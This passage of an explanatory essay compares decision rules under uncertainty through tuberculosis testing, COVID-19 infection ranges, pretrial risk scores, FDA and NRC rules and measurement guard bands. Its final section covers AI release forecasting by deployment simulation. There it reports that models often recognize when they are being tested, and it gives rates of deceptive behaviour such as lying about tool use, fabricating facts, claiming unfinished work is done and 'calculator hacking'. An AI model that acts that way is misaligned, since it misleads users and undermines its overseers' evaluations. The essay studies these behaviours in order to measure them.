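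Waiting for a study also delays the model's benefits. Suppose the 10 million conversations are a year's use and the company withholds the model until a study reveals the exact harm rate. With flat priors on accuracy, waiting is worthwhile only if the study takes less than about six weeks. With a flat distribution over the range, the limit is about five months, because the company expects to gain less from releasing and has more to learn from the study. A company that can withdraw its model could avoid the delay by releasing first and labeling while the model is in use, but one that plans to publish the weights can't do this because it couldn't withdraw them later.

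### Choosing a sample size by near-optimality

Medical researchers usually choose a sample size based on statistical power, the chance that a significance test will detect an effect of a stated size. By convention, power should be at least 80%. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, argued that no such cutoff can separate adequate studies from inadequate ones, and recommended alternatives, including value-of-information methods.

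Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, proposed choosing a trial's sample size by asking how large a loss, ε, the decision-maker will tolerate. The sample is large enough when some decision rule has a largest average regret of ε or less.

Suppose two treatments either succeed or fail, and ε is one success per 100 patients. A doctor who adopts the treatment with the better results in the trial needs 145 patients per treatment. A doctor who adopts the new treatment only if it passes a test at the 5% level needs 3,488. The first doctor is likely to choose wrongly only when the treatments are nearly equal, so those mistakes lose few successes. The second often keeps the old treatment when the new one is moderately better, and making that rare takes a much larger trial.

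A power calculation can also miss the worst case, because it is based on only one effect size. In Manski and Tetenov's calculations, a trial with 80% power to detect a difference of 10 percentage points has an average regret of about 2 points if the true difference is 10, but at other true differences its average regret can reach 3.4 points. They later applied their method to a melanoma trial that enrolled 1,939 patients, and found that 488 would have been enough to meet a tolerance implied by the investigators' power calculation.

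The saving is similar for a company that counts harmful conversations by hand. Suppose it will accept an average regret of 20 per 100,000 and its reviewers make no errors. It needs to read about 4,000 random conversations if it releases whenever the estimated rate is below 450 per 100,000, but about 80,000 if it releases only when a 5% test rejects the hypothesis that the rate is 450 or more.

The tolerance can also determine what to measure. Running the judge on more conversations would leave the largest regret at 132. Narrowing sensitivity as in the example would lower it to 44, and narrowing specificity would lower it to 75, so only the first would be enough if the company will tolerate 50. Opocher treats such choices as one problem, in which a researcher with a fixed budget chooses the data, estimator and decision rule together to minimize the largest regret.

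These calculations need limits on how large the effect could be. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) shows that minimax regret gives no useful guidance on sample size unless those limits are sufficiently strong, and that even then the recommended sample size can change a lot when the limits change. A developer should therefore write down its tolerance and its accuracy intervals before it decides how much labeling to pay for.

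### When no affordable data would help

When a harm is very rare, or the model must ship before anyone can label enough conversations, the company may have to decide with the range it has. It can still narrow the range by making a stronger assumption, as long as it says so. In the running example, assuming either that specificity is at most 0.9976 or that sensitivity is at least 0.89 would bring the whole range below 450. If the company publishes the assumed value alongside the original range, outsiders can argue about a specific claim, and someone who has read many of the judge's flags may know whether it is plausible.

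Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for studies that may have missed a confounding factor. They find the strongest confounding at which giving everyone the new policy is still the minimax-regret choice. A release report could likewise give the lowest judge sensitivity at which the company would still release the model to everyone.

The company could also restrict the release. Giving the model to 61% of users limits the largest regret to 132, if harm shrinks with access. It could also switch off a feature that produces many of the flags. If the remaining conversations had a flag rate of 0.35%, their range would be 0 to 417, which is below T. This assumes that the judge is as accurate on those conversations as on the rest and that they are just as valuable to users.

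If neither option is acceptable, the decision depends on values, and the company should say that too. Releasing the model to everyone means accepting a possible loss of 218 for a possible gain of 338. A critic may agree with the company about every flag and accuracy interval and still refuse that gamble, and judging more conversations in the same way would not change either side's mind. The company can at least state which losses it was willing to risk, who would bear them and who made the choice.

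## Calculations on real decisions: tuberculosis, COVID-19 and pretrial release

Doctors, governments and courts also act on rates that nobody knows exactly, and researchers have calculated ranges for some of their decisions. The error rates of a tuberculosis test are uncertain, like those of an AI judge. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, official counts missed many infections. A court that always follows the same release rule never finds out what would have happened under another.

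### Testing and treating for tuberculosis

In 2010 the World Health Organization endorsed Xpert, a tuberculosis test that is faster and more accurate than the usual method, examining sputum for bacteria under a microscope. But later trials found that introducing Xpert did not reduce illness or deaths. Cassidy and Manski (2019), in *Tuberculosis diagnosis and treatment under uncertainty*, modeled how a clinician decides whether to order such a test and whether to give antibiotics, with or without a test result.

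The clinician knows a patient's risk only as a range, mainly for reasons other than small samples. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, explains that studies report illness rates and test accuracy for broad groups, while the clinician sees a patient with a particular age, history and symptoms. *Managing "Deep" Uncertainty in Global Health*, a Center for Global Development summary by Cassidy and Manski, also cites underreporting and misdiagnosis, and notes that a trial on otherwise healthy adults may not apply to children with other illnesses.

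If the clinician knew the risk, antibiotics would be the better choice whenever the risk was above the treatment threshold. That threshold is 10% if the benefit of treating a sick patient is again nine times the harm of treating a healthy one. A test can change the treatment only if the risk is below 10% after a negative result and above 10% after a positive one. Otherwise the clinician would make the same choice whatever the result, and should skip the test.

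Some illustrative figures (not Cassidy and Manski's) show how the three rules differ. Suppose that 20% to 40% of patients with certain symptoms have tuberculosis, and that the test has a sensitivity of 0.80 to 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. After a positive result the risk is at least 91%, so the clinician treats. After a negative result the risk lies between

0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 2.5%

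and

0.40 × 0.20 / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.98) ≈ 12.0%

This range includes the 10% threshold, and the rules give three different answers:

| Rule | What it compares | Share of patients with negative results who get antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, flat prior over the range | mean risk of 7.2% with 10% | none |
| Worst-case rule | highest risk of 12.0% with 10% | all |
| Minimax regret | (12.0 − 10) / (12.0 − 2.5) | about 21% |

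The worst-case rule favors giving antibiotics here because doing nothing no longer has a fixed value. In the running example it did, and the rule favored withholding the model. Treated and untreated patients both do worse as the risk of illness rises, so both options are at their worst when the risk is 12%, and at that risk antibiotics are better.

In this example, a clinician who follows the worst-case rule treats everyone, including patients who test negative, and so has no reason to order Xpert. Cassidy and Manski offer a similar explanation for the disappointing trials. For some groups of patients, treating without a test can remain the best choice even after a better test arrives, in which case the new test makes no difference to their treatment.

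Cassidy and Manski propose applying minimax regret separately to each of four choices: whether to test, and whether to treat an untested patient, one who tests positive and one who tests negative. When a range includes the threshold, the clinician assigns patients to the options at random, in proportions like the 21% above. Cassidy and Manski do not work out all three rules for the whole sequence of decisions. Expected utility would need a prior, which they find hard to justify, and Manski says the other two rules appear to require complex new analysis.

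Manski defends this shortcut of deciding the steps separately as realistic when a different clinician takes each step. But it leaves out how the value of a test depends on what the clinician will do with the result. A clinic that gives antibiotics to a fifth of the patients who test negative gets less out of testing than one that follows every result.

Random assignment also lets clinicians learn, as it does in Manski's adaptive diversification. Testing a random group shows how often the test is positive, and treating random groups after the test shows how many patients with each result were ill. But this works only if clinicians eventually find out who had tuberculosis. Van Lieshout Titan, Dodd and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of incorrect tuberculosis diagnoses in low- and middle-income countries and found substantial uncertainty, with both false positives and false negatives.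 In a clinic that never confirms its diagnoses, clinicians would learn from diversification much more slowly than the model implies.

The model also assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect whether anyone else gets infected, which is a strong assumption for an airborne disease. If treating a sick patient also protects their family, the benefit is larger and the threshold is lower. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% raises the minimax-regret share in the example from 21% to about 74%.

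Xpert had practical problems as well as test errors. The Center for Global Development's *Uncertainty Matters*, a commentary on Cassidy and Manski's paper, reports that the machines need constant electricity and air conditioning and that some countries ran out of cartridges. A range based only on accuracy and illness rates would therefore have overstated the test's benefit to patients. Kenya nevertheless announced in June 2019 that it would pay for Xpert with public money, at a cost of about 0.2% of its public health budget. The commentary recommends that health systems pay for a new technology on condition that someone studies it in use, as US Medicare sometimes does. This is similar to partially releasing an AI model while the company collects data on it.

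### Infection rates early in the pandemic

Manski suggested in NBER's *Patient Care under Uncertainty in Normal and COVID-19 Times* that the tuberculosis method should also work for diagnosing and treating COVID-19. In April 2020, however, governments did not know how many people had caught the virus. Manski and Molinari calculated ranges for the infection rate in Illinois, New York and Italy.

By April 6, Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population, New York 1.7% and Italy 1.2%. With no assumption about the people not tested, the range for Illinois's infection rate would have covered more than 99 percentage points.

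Manski and Molinari made two main assumptions. They supposed that people who got tested were at least as likely to be infected as people who did not, which was credible because testing usually required symptoms or contact with a known case. They also supposed that every positive result was right and that 60% to 90% of negative results were. In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive. If 40% of the negative results were wrong, the infected share of the people tested was

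19.5% + 0.4 × 80.5% = 51.7%

and the share in the whole state could not be higher. The bottom of the range, 0.1%, supposes that no untested person was infected. The same steps gave 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

One attempt to narrow the range used a guess by Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, that 25% to 50% of infected people had no symptoms. He said that he had no scientific data yet. Adding his guess raised the bottom of the range for Illinois from 0.1% to 0.2% and left the top unchanged. The guess was weakly supported and would have changed hardly any decision.

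Even ranges this wide put an upper limit on how deadly the virus was. By April 6, 12.5% of Italians with a confirmed infection had died. Manski and Molinari divided deaths by their range for infections and found that at most 8.6% of all infected Italians had died by then, so the death rate among confirmed cases overstated the rate among everyone infected.

Even this answer depended on the assumption about negative results. If at least 10% of them were wrong, Italy had about 44% more infected people than had tested positive, which alone lowers the upper limit from 12.5% to 8.6%. If every negative result had been right, the limit would have stayed at 12.5%. Manski and Molinari also warn that some of the infected would fall seriously ill later, so the share who died could eventually exceed 8.6%.

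The ranges could not show whether COVID-19 was about as deadly as flu, as some people claimed at the time. Flu kills roughly 0.1% of the people it infects, and the lower limit for Italy was about 0.05% (0.1% in the paper, after rounding), so a flu-like rate remained possible. The ranges also could not show which of the three places had the most infections, because they overlapped almost completely.

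The range for intensive care was 0% to 2% of infected Italians. It is less useful than it looks because the counts covered only people in intensive care on a given day and fell as patients recovered. The share who would ever need intensive care could have been higher.

### What stronger assumptions added

Stoye reanalyzed the same data, replacing the assumption about negative results with a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95. Stoye then added assumptions about how well testing was targeted, such as that an infected person's odds of getting tested were at least twice an uninfected person's. The table gives the ranges for April 6:

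| Assumptions | Illinois | New York | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 90% of negative results correct (Manski and Molinari) | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.3% to 51.0% |
| Sensitivity of 0.70 to 0.95 (Stoye) | 0.1% to 27.9% | 0.7% to 58.3% | 0.2% to 26.3% |
| The same, with odds of testing at least 2 times higher if infected | 0.1% to 16.2% | 0.7% to 41.4% | 0.2% to 15.3% |
| The same, with odds at least 5 times higher | 0.1% to 8.9% | 0.7% to 26.4% | 0.2% to 8.4% |

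Replacing Manski and Molinari's assumption (first row) with Stoye's (second row) nearly halves the ranges for Illinois and Italy, and Stoye argues that it does so with no loss of credibility. Manski and Molinari's assumption implied that the test in Illinois had a sensitivity between 0.38 and 0.71, almost all of which is below 0.70, the low end given by medical reviews. Stoye's assumption implied that 90% to 99% of negative results in Illinois were correct, which would have surprised few experts. The change made less difference in New York because 41% of tests there were positive, which left fewer negative results in doubt.

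The lower rows are harder to defend. Stoye calls a factor of five restrictive and suggests using it to see how the results respond. A government that used the last row would be relying mainly on a guess about who got tested.

Stoye's second row already casts doubt on the comparison with flu. It implies that at least 0.10% of infected Italians had died by April 6, twice the earlier lower limit. By April 24 the lower limit was 0.26%, against 0.10% under Manski and Molinari's assumption. The upper limit hardly moved until Stoye also limited how well targeted the tests could have been. For April 24, it fell from 12.8% to 9.1% if infected people's odds of getting tested were at most 100 times higher than uninfected people's, and to 1.3% if they were at most 10 times higher.

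Neither paper chose a policy, but their ranges can show when the decision would have depended on the rule used. Suppose a government would lift its restrictions only if more than 60% of people had already been infected. Manski and Molinari's ranges rule this out in Illinois and Italy, and Stoye's second row rules it out in New York too, so the government would have kept its restrictions under every decision rule. If the threshold were 20%, the second row would leave the decision unsettled in all three places. Assuming that infected people had at least twice the odds of getting tested would settle it in Illinois and Italy but not in New York.

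An assumption can also fail when reused in a new place. Stoye applied both versions to California in August 2020, when fewer tests were positive. The assumption about negative results gave a range of 3.7% to 43.8% and implied that the test missed at least 60% of infected people. The assumption about sensitivity gave 1.6% to 9.0%. Stoye acknowledges that Manski and Molinari might not have used their numbers there. A developer that reuses old calibration figures could look for the same problem by working out what else those figures imply.

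Clinicians do need to know how often negative results are correct, and Cassidy and Manski want researchers to report that directly. This is compatible with Stoye's advice. In the tuberculosis example above, the calculation starts from sensitivity and specificity and ends with the risk after a negative result, which the clinician compares with the threshold.

### Redesigning a pretrial risk score

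When American police arrest someone, a judge decides whether to release that person before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges get advice from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that adds up points for age, current charges and criminal history. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) looked for changes to this system that would not make outcomes worse.

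Part of the system flags people at higher risk of committing a violent crime if released. A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offense gets 2 points, plus 1 for another pending charge and 1 for an earlier conviction. The system flags anyone with 4 or more points and automatically recommends cash bail. For most other people, it combines two scores, one for missing court dates and one for new crimes of any kind, each on a scale of 1 to 6. If both are below 5, it recommends a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return). Otherwise, it recommends cash bail.

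The uncertainty comes from the fixed rule for flagging arrestees. Everyone with 4 points gets a flag, so the data include nobody with 4 points and no flag. An experiment randomly varied whether a judge saw the assessment (the judge saw it in 948 of 1,891 cases), but it did not vary the scores. To predict the effect of removing a flag, the researchers had to make assumptions about how outcomes differ between groups of arrestees, and those assumptions gave only a range of possible effects.

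They then searched for the scoring rule with the best worst-case result relative to the existing rule. They call this minimizing worst-case regret, but because they compare each rule with the existing one instead of the best available one, they are applying the worst-case rule, with the existing rule's result counted as zero.

An invented case shows why that matters. Suppose 8% of the people with 4 points commit a violent crime while they have the flag, and the assumptions imply that between 7% and 10% would do so without it. Count the harm of an unnecessary flag as 1 unit per person. Removing the flag then saves 1 unit and adds at most 0.02 violent crimes per person. If a violent crime counts as 40 units, the extra crimes cost at most 0.8 units, so the change is an improvement everywhere in the range. If a violent crime counts as 100 units, removing the flag could lose 1 unit or gain 2:

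| Rule | Decision if a violent crime counts as 100 units |
|---|---|
| Worst case compared with the existing score | keep every flag |
| Minimax regret | remove the flag for two-thirds of the group |
| Expected loss with a flat prior | remove the flag for everyone |

The actual results had the same pattern. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave violent crime a low enough weight, they could safely change the score to classify some people as lower risk. When they gave it a high weight, their method left the score unchanged. So that part of the answer depends on a value judgment about how many unnecessary flags are as bad as one violent crime, much as the release decision depends on T.

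The researchers could not safely change the overall recommendation between a signature bond and cash bail, because the data were too noisy to show with reasonable confidence that any new rule would beat the old one. Violent crime was rare in the sample, with 80 cases among the 1,410 people released on a signature bond and 29 among the 481 given cash bail, or about 6% in each group. A single judge also heard all the cases and was free to ignore the advice, which made the effect of a new recommendation more uncertain.

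The county's data do not show whether a different rule would be better. The method keeps the existing rule whenever the evidence is weak, so with a sample this noisy it would also have kept a bad one. A county official could easily misread this result as support for the current recommendations. If the existing rule leads judges to jail people who would have caused no harm, keeping it harms those people, and a worst-case comparison with the existing score counts that harm as zero.

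That bias has a practical justification, because courts have to explain their rules in public and a change is easier to defend when it comes with a limit on the chance of making things worse. An AI company replacing one model with another could use the same method, with the current model as the baseline. But Ben-Michael and colleagues could observe outcomes under the existing score directly, whereas the company has to rely on an imperfect judge to assess its current model.

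### Whether the decisions turned out better

These calculations show how far each assumption narrows a range and that the rules can lead to different decisions on realistic numbers, but not that patients, populations or defendants were better off. Cassidy and Manski modeled diversification but did not try it in clinics, and the "safe" score is safe only if its assumptions about unobserved outcomes hold.

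Manski describes a COVID-19 trial of lopinavir–ritonavir, published in March 2020, in which 19.2% of the 99 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 100 on standard care alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and a US treatment panel recommended against the drug. Under the rule that Manski and Tetenov prefer, doctors would have chosen the drug because it did better in the trial. By the usual approximation, the largest average regret in a trial of this size is about 1.2 deaths per 100 patients under their rule, compared with about 7 when doctors wait for a significant result.

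The panel's advice turned out to be right about this drug. RECOVERY, a British trial, compared the drug with usual care in about 5,000 patients. Within 28 days, 23% of those given the drug had died, against 22% of those on usual care. But this doesn't refute Manski and Tetenov's rule, which limits average losses over many possible trials and will sometimes pick the wrong treatment. A drug that really cut deaths by 6 percentage points would often have failed the same significance test.

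To find out which rule works better, someone would have to apply different rules to many similar decisions and compare the outcomes. Health services could do this by randomly assigning rules to clinics. The Dane County experiment came close, since it randomized whether the judge saw the score. A developer that releases a few models a year makes too few release decisions to compare rules this way, but it could try different rules on smaller, more frequent decisions, such as whether to switch on a new feature.

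## How drug, nuclear and measurement rules treat an uncertain number at a limit

Regulators and standards bodies must write their decision rules in advance, and each rule must specify which number to compare with the limit. For diabetes drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the upper end of a confidence interval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the mean of a probability distribution. Laboratories that follow the international guide on measurement compare the measured value with a limit they have moved to allow for error.

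### Diabetes drugs and the upper end of an interval

Drugs that lower blood sugar can also damage the heart. FDA (2018) describes the results that raised this concern, including those for muraglitazar. In muraglitazar's trials, 35 of 2,374 patients taking the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, as did 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. The estimated risk ratio was 2.23, but with only 44 events the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 4.66.

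FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) therefore recommended a test for every new type 2 diabetes drug. The company estimates the ratio of cardiovascular risk with the drug to risk without it, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval determines what happens next:

| Upper end of the interval | What FDA recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | run a further large trial before applying for approval |
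| 1.3 to 1.8 | approval possible, usually with a required trial afterwards |
| below 1.3 | approval possible, usually with no further cardiovascular trial |

Approval in the lower two zones also depended on the drug's overall benefits and risks. FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its interval was below 1.8. With an upper end of 1.8, the lower end would be 1.25, so the whole interval would indicate extra risk.

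The two limits required trials of very different sizes. If the drug and comparison groups are equally large, then approximately

upper end = estimated ratio × exp(3.92 / √number of events)

With 40 events and an estimated ratio of exactly 1, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.86, which is above the 1.8 limit for approval. If a drug does not change the risk, its trials need about 122 events to have a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 610 to have the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit.

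Actual trials followed this pattern. SUSTAIN-6, a semaglutide trial meant to rule out a ratio of 1.8 before approval, required at least 122 events and enrolled 3,297 patients. SAVOR-TIMI, a saxagliptin trial, enrolled 16,492 patients and recorded 1,222 events, compared with the 40 that FDA counted in the drug's original application. The count rose from 38 to 1,302 for liraglutide and from 18 to 621 for alogliptin.

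Comparing the upper end of an interval with a limit resembles the worst-case rule but, like the test in *Noisy but Valid*, tolerates some error. A drug with a true ratio of 1.8 has a 2.5% chance of passing the first limit. With 122 events, a drug with a true ratio of 1.3 has about a 44% chance of passing it. FDA accepted this because a later trial would usually follow. The middle zone therefore works somewhat like a partial release, but it limits how long the uncertainty lasts rather than how many patients can get the drug.

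By 2018, companies had completed eight such trials. None found extra risk of the cardiovascular events they were designed to measure, and some found a reduction. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), the agency's advisers voted 10 to 9 that companies should still rule out an unacceptable risk for every new drug. Most wanted to replace the two-step test, and many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. By the same calculation as above, a limit of 1.5 would require about 256 events.

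FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced it, sets no standard limit on the risk ratio. It calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug in late-stage trials and minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. FDA can still ask a company to rule out a particular degree of risk if there is a specific concern. A 2023 FDA document on measuring the drugs' effectiveness still called the 2020 guidance a draft.

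The new draft allows much more uncertainty. If the drug and comparison groups each have 4,000 patient-years of data, and 1 patient in 100 has an event each year, there will be about 80 events in total. If the estimated ratio is 1, the upper end of its confidence interval will then be about 1.55.

This change makes sense if results from earlier drugs help predict those of new ones, because eight reassuring results reduce the expected value of another large trial. But most of the committee thought each drug should be judged individually, since nobody knew why some of them protected the heart. The old rule may also partly explain the reassuring results, if companies dropped worrying drugs early because they expected them to fail.

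### Nuclear plants and the mean

A US nuclear plant needs NRC's approval for many changes to its design or operation, such as testing some valves less often. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which is Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how a plant can show that a change adds little risk. Engineers combine the failure rates of equipment and operators to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged, then compare the increase with these guidelines:

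| Increase in core damage, per reactor-year | How NRC treats the application |
|---|---|
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | considers it if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| above 1 in 100,000 | does not normally consider it |

The limits for large, early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower. The NRC treats all these limits as approximate and reviews an application more carefully when its results are close to a limit.

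The failure rates are uncertain, so engineers give each one a probability distribution. They combine these into a distribution for the increase in risk and compare its mean with the guidelines. NRC says means are appropriate because of how it developed the guidelines. Elsewhere, it says it allows only small increases in risk partly because of uncertainty. Comparing an upper limit with guidelines that already contain a margin would count some of the same uncertainty twice.

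The mean takes uncertainty into account. Suppose the median estimate of an increase is 0.4 in a million, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 1.2 in a million. If the distribution is lognormal, a common choice for failure rates, the mean is about 0.5 in a million. If there is instead a 5% chance that the true figure is above 4 in a million, the mean is about 1.07 in a million. The change then falls under the stricter second row of the table, although the median is the same.

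Engineers must also allow for errors that several components share. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail, and their shared failure probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000. The probability that both fail is then either 1 or 9 in a million, which averages to 5 in a million. Multiplying the average failure probability by itself gives 4 in a million, which is too low.

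Averaging works less well when experts disagree about the model itself, such as how to represent human error, because any probabilities given to the competing models would be subjective. The NRC therefore asks the plant's operator to identify reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse, and to check whether the result would still meet the guidelines. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it is at least as well founded as the original assumption.

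The analysis can also leave out a source of risk, such as poor management, because nobody knows how to calculate its effect. The plant's operator can try to show that the missing risk is too small to matter, or design the change so that the risk does not affect it. The NRC expects the operator to introduce a change more slowly and in phases when uncertainty is high and the change could affect equipment across the plant.

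Comparing a mean with a limit is the same as comparing Bayesian expected loss with a limit when loss rises in proportion to risk. The check on alternative assumptions is closer to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, since the plant's operator calculates a mean under each assumption and looks at the worst. NRC is less strict than that rule, because it does not require an exhaustive search for alternatives and can respond to a bad result with extra safeguards or monitoring instead of a refusal.

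### Measurements and guard bands

Factories and laboratories face a similar problem when they measure a product whose true value must lie within a tolerance. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology covers this problem in JCGM 106, which OIML republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) and ISO/IEC adopted as part 4 of *Uncertainty of measurement*.

Under simple acceptance, an inspector accepts an item if its measured value is within the tolerance. When that value is right at a limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. A guard band reduces one kind of error by moving the acceptance limit:

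acceptance limit = upper tolerance limit − r × U

U is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement, and r is a multiplier that someone has to choose. A positive r moves the limit inward, which makes it harder to accept a bad item. A common choice is r = 1, which keeps the chance that an accepted item is bad below about 2.3% if errors are normally distributed. FDA's test worked in nearly the same way. It required the upper end of a 95% interval to be below 1.3, which amounts to a guard band of about two standard errors on a logarithmic scale.

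A negative r moves the limit outward, which lowers the chance of rejecting a good item. OIML gives the example of police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, they should issue tickets only at measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more.

Consumer's risk is the chance that an item is bad and the inspector accepts it. Producer's risk is the chance that an item is good and the inspector rejects it. Both are shares of all items inspected.

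In the guide's main example, a factory makes 1,500-ohm resistors that must be within 0.2 ohms of that value. Their true values are normally distributed around 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 90 in 100 are good. The inspector's meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, which makes U 0.08 ohms. The inspector accepts resistors that measure within 0.18 ohms of 1,500, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 ohms, a quarter of U. Of every 100 resistors, the inspector accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one (a consumer's risk of 1%), and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones (a producer's risk of 7%).

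The same calculation for other acceptance limits gives:

| Accept if within | r | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 ohms | −1 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.20 ohms | 0 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.18 ohms | 0.25 | 1.0% | 7% |
| 0.12 ohms | 1 | 0.05% | 25% |

With the common choice of r = 1, the factory would throw away good resistors amounting to a quarter of its output. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs, and OIML leaves the choice to business or policy. Among these four limits, 0.12 ohms is cheapest only if shipping a bad resistor costs more than about 19 times as much as discarding a good one. If it costs between 3.5 and about 19 times as much, 0.18 ohms is cheapest.

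With r fixed at 1, a guard band resembles the worst-case rule, because the factory accepts an item only if nearly all the values consistent with the measurement are within tolerance. If the factory instead chooses r to minimize total cost, it is using Bayesian expected loss, with its production record as the prior. Minimax regret does not appear in any of these three official documents, although the phased introductions that NRC expects resemble the partial releases under minimax regret.

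### When more data do not narrow the range

These rules mostly deal with uncertainty that more or better data can reduce. A factory can buy a better meter, and a drug company that misses the limit can run a larger trial. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*, a review of diabetes trials, found that the width of the confidence intervals was closely related to trial size.

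An AI company that copied the FDA's test could easily apply it to the wrong interval. In the running example, the confidence interval from a million judged conversations ends at 352, so the model would pass at a threshold of 450, even though the range for the harm rate extends to 668.

Drug trials can have this problem too, because someone has to decide which medical events count. If doctors miss the same share of events in both groups, the risk ratio does not change, but false events do change it. Suppose 3% of patients on a drug and 2% of the others have a real event, so the true ratio is 1.5. If doctors also wrongly record an event for 2% of the remaining patients in each group, the recorded ratio is about 1.25. A large enough trial would then put the whole confidence interval below 1.3, even though the true ratio is 1.5.

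To reduce such errors, FDA recommended in 2008 that an independent committee review each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Ten years later, some of its advisers thought this review might be needed to exclude false events, while others worried that it could introduce bias. For an AI company, the equivalent is to have people read flagged conversations without knowing which model produced them.

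For guard bands, OIML assumes that the laboratory has already corrected all recognized, significant systematic errors. A company that doesn't know how accurate its judge is cannot fully make that correction. In the running example, the single estimate has to be below about 160 to keep the top of the range below 450. A guard band that covers the worst case is therefore about 290 units wide, and judging more conversations does not shrink it.

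The judge's errors also bias the company's test results in the same direction for every model. If the judge's true sensitivity is 0.60 and its true specificity is 0.999, the guard band is exactly right, and every model with a harm rate below 450 passes. If those values are 0.90 and 0.996, even a harmless model fails. The producer's risk, which is the chance that an acceptable model fails, is zero with the first judge and 100% with the second, so an average of the two would not describe the risk to a company that uses a single judge.

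NRC's approach fits this problem best because it separates the uncertainties that engineers can average from those they cannot. An AI company could average over the accuracies that are consistent with its human labels, which gives a mean harm rate of 339 under the flat priors used earlier. It could then test the assumptions that it cannot check against the labels, such as whether an old calibration applies to the new model. The mean would stay below 450 even if sensitivity were 0.60, but it would be about 541 if specificity were 0.999. The company would then have to restrict the release until it had evidence that specificity is lower.

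A release decision would also have to consider harms that the judge does not look for. The diabetes trials focused on cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, but SAVOR-TIMI also found more hospital stays for heart failure, and the CANVAS trials of another drug found more amputations. A low upper limit on the harms the trials focused on would not have ruled out either.

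## How AI developers use uncertain misbehavior rates in release decisions

Regulators can base a rule on an estimate once there is an accepted way to produce it, but AI developers have only recently begun to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. OpenAI has published one forecasting method, deployment simulation, and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

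Developers usually test a model on prompts written or selected because they are likely to cause trouble. These tests show how the model behaves on those prompts, but not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Models can also often recognize when they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labeled about 99% or more of the traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations.

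Deployment simulation starts from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven of these, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging delusions, involve harmful content or conversations with vulnerable users. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that is not done. OpenAI uses the share of flagged replies to forecast the misbehavior rate after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with it and compares the two rates. GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, so the simulation seems to keep models from recognizing that they are being tested.

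The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Rates may differ for those groups. The rates are per 100,000 replies, not per 100,000 conversations. The model can misbehave in any reply, and a conversation can have many, so a release threshold has to use the same unit as the forecast.

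### How accurate the forecasts were

The median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study. If the true flag rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much worse. These are six of the 20 for GPT-5.4:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
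|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behavior was far below the previous model's rate, but the actual rate was triple the previous model's and 21 times the forecast.

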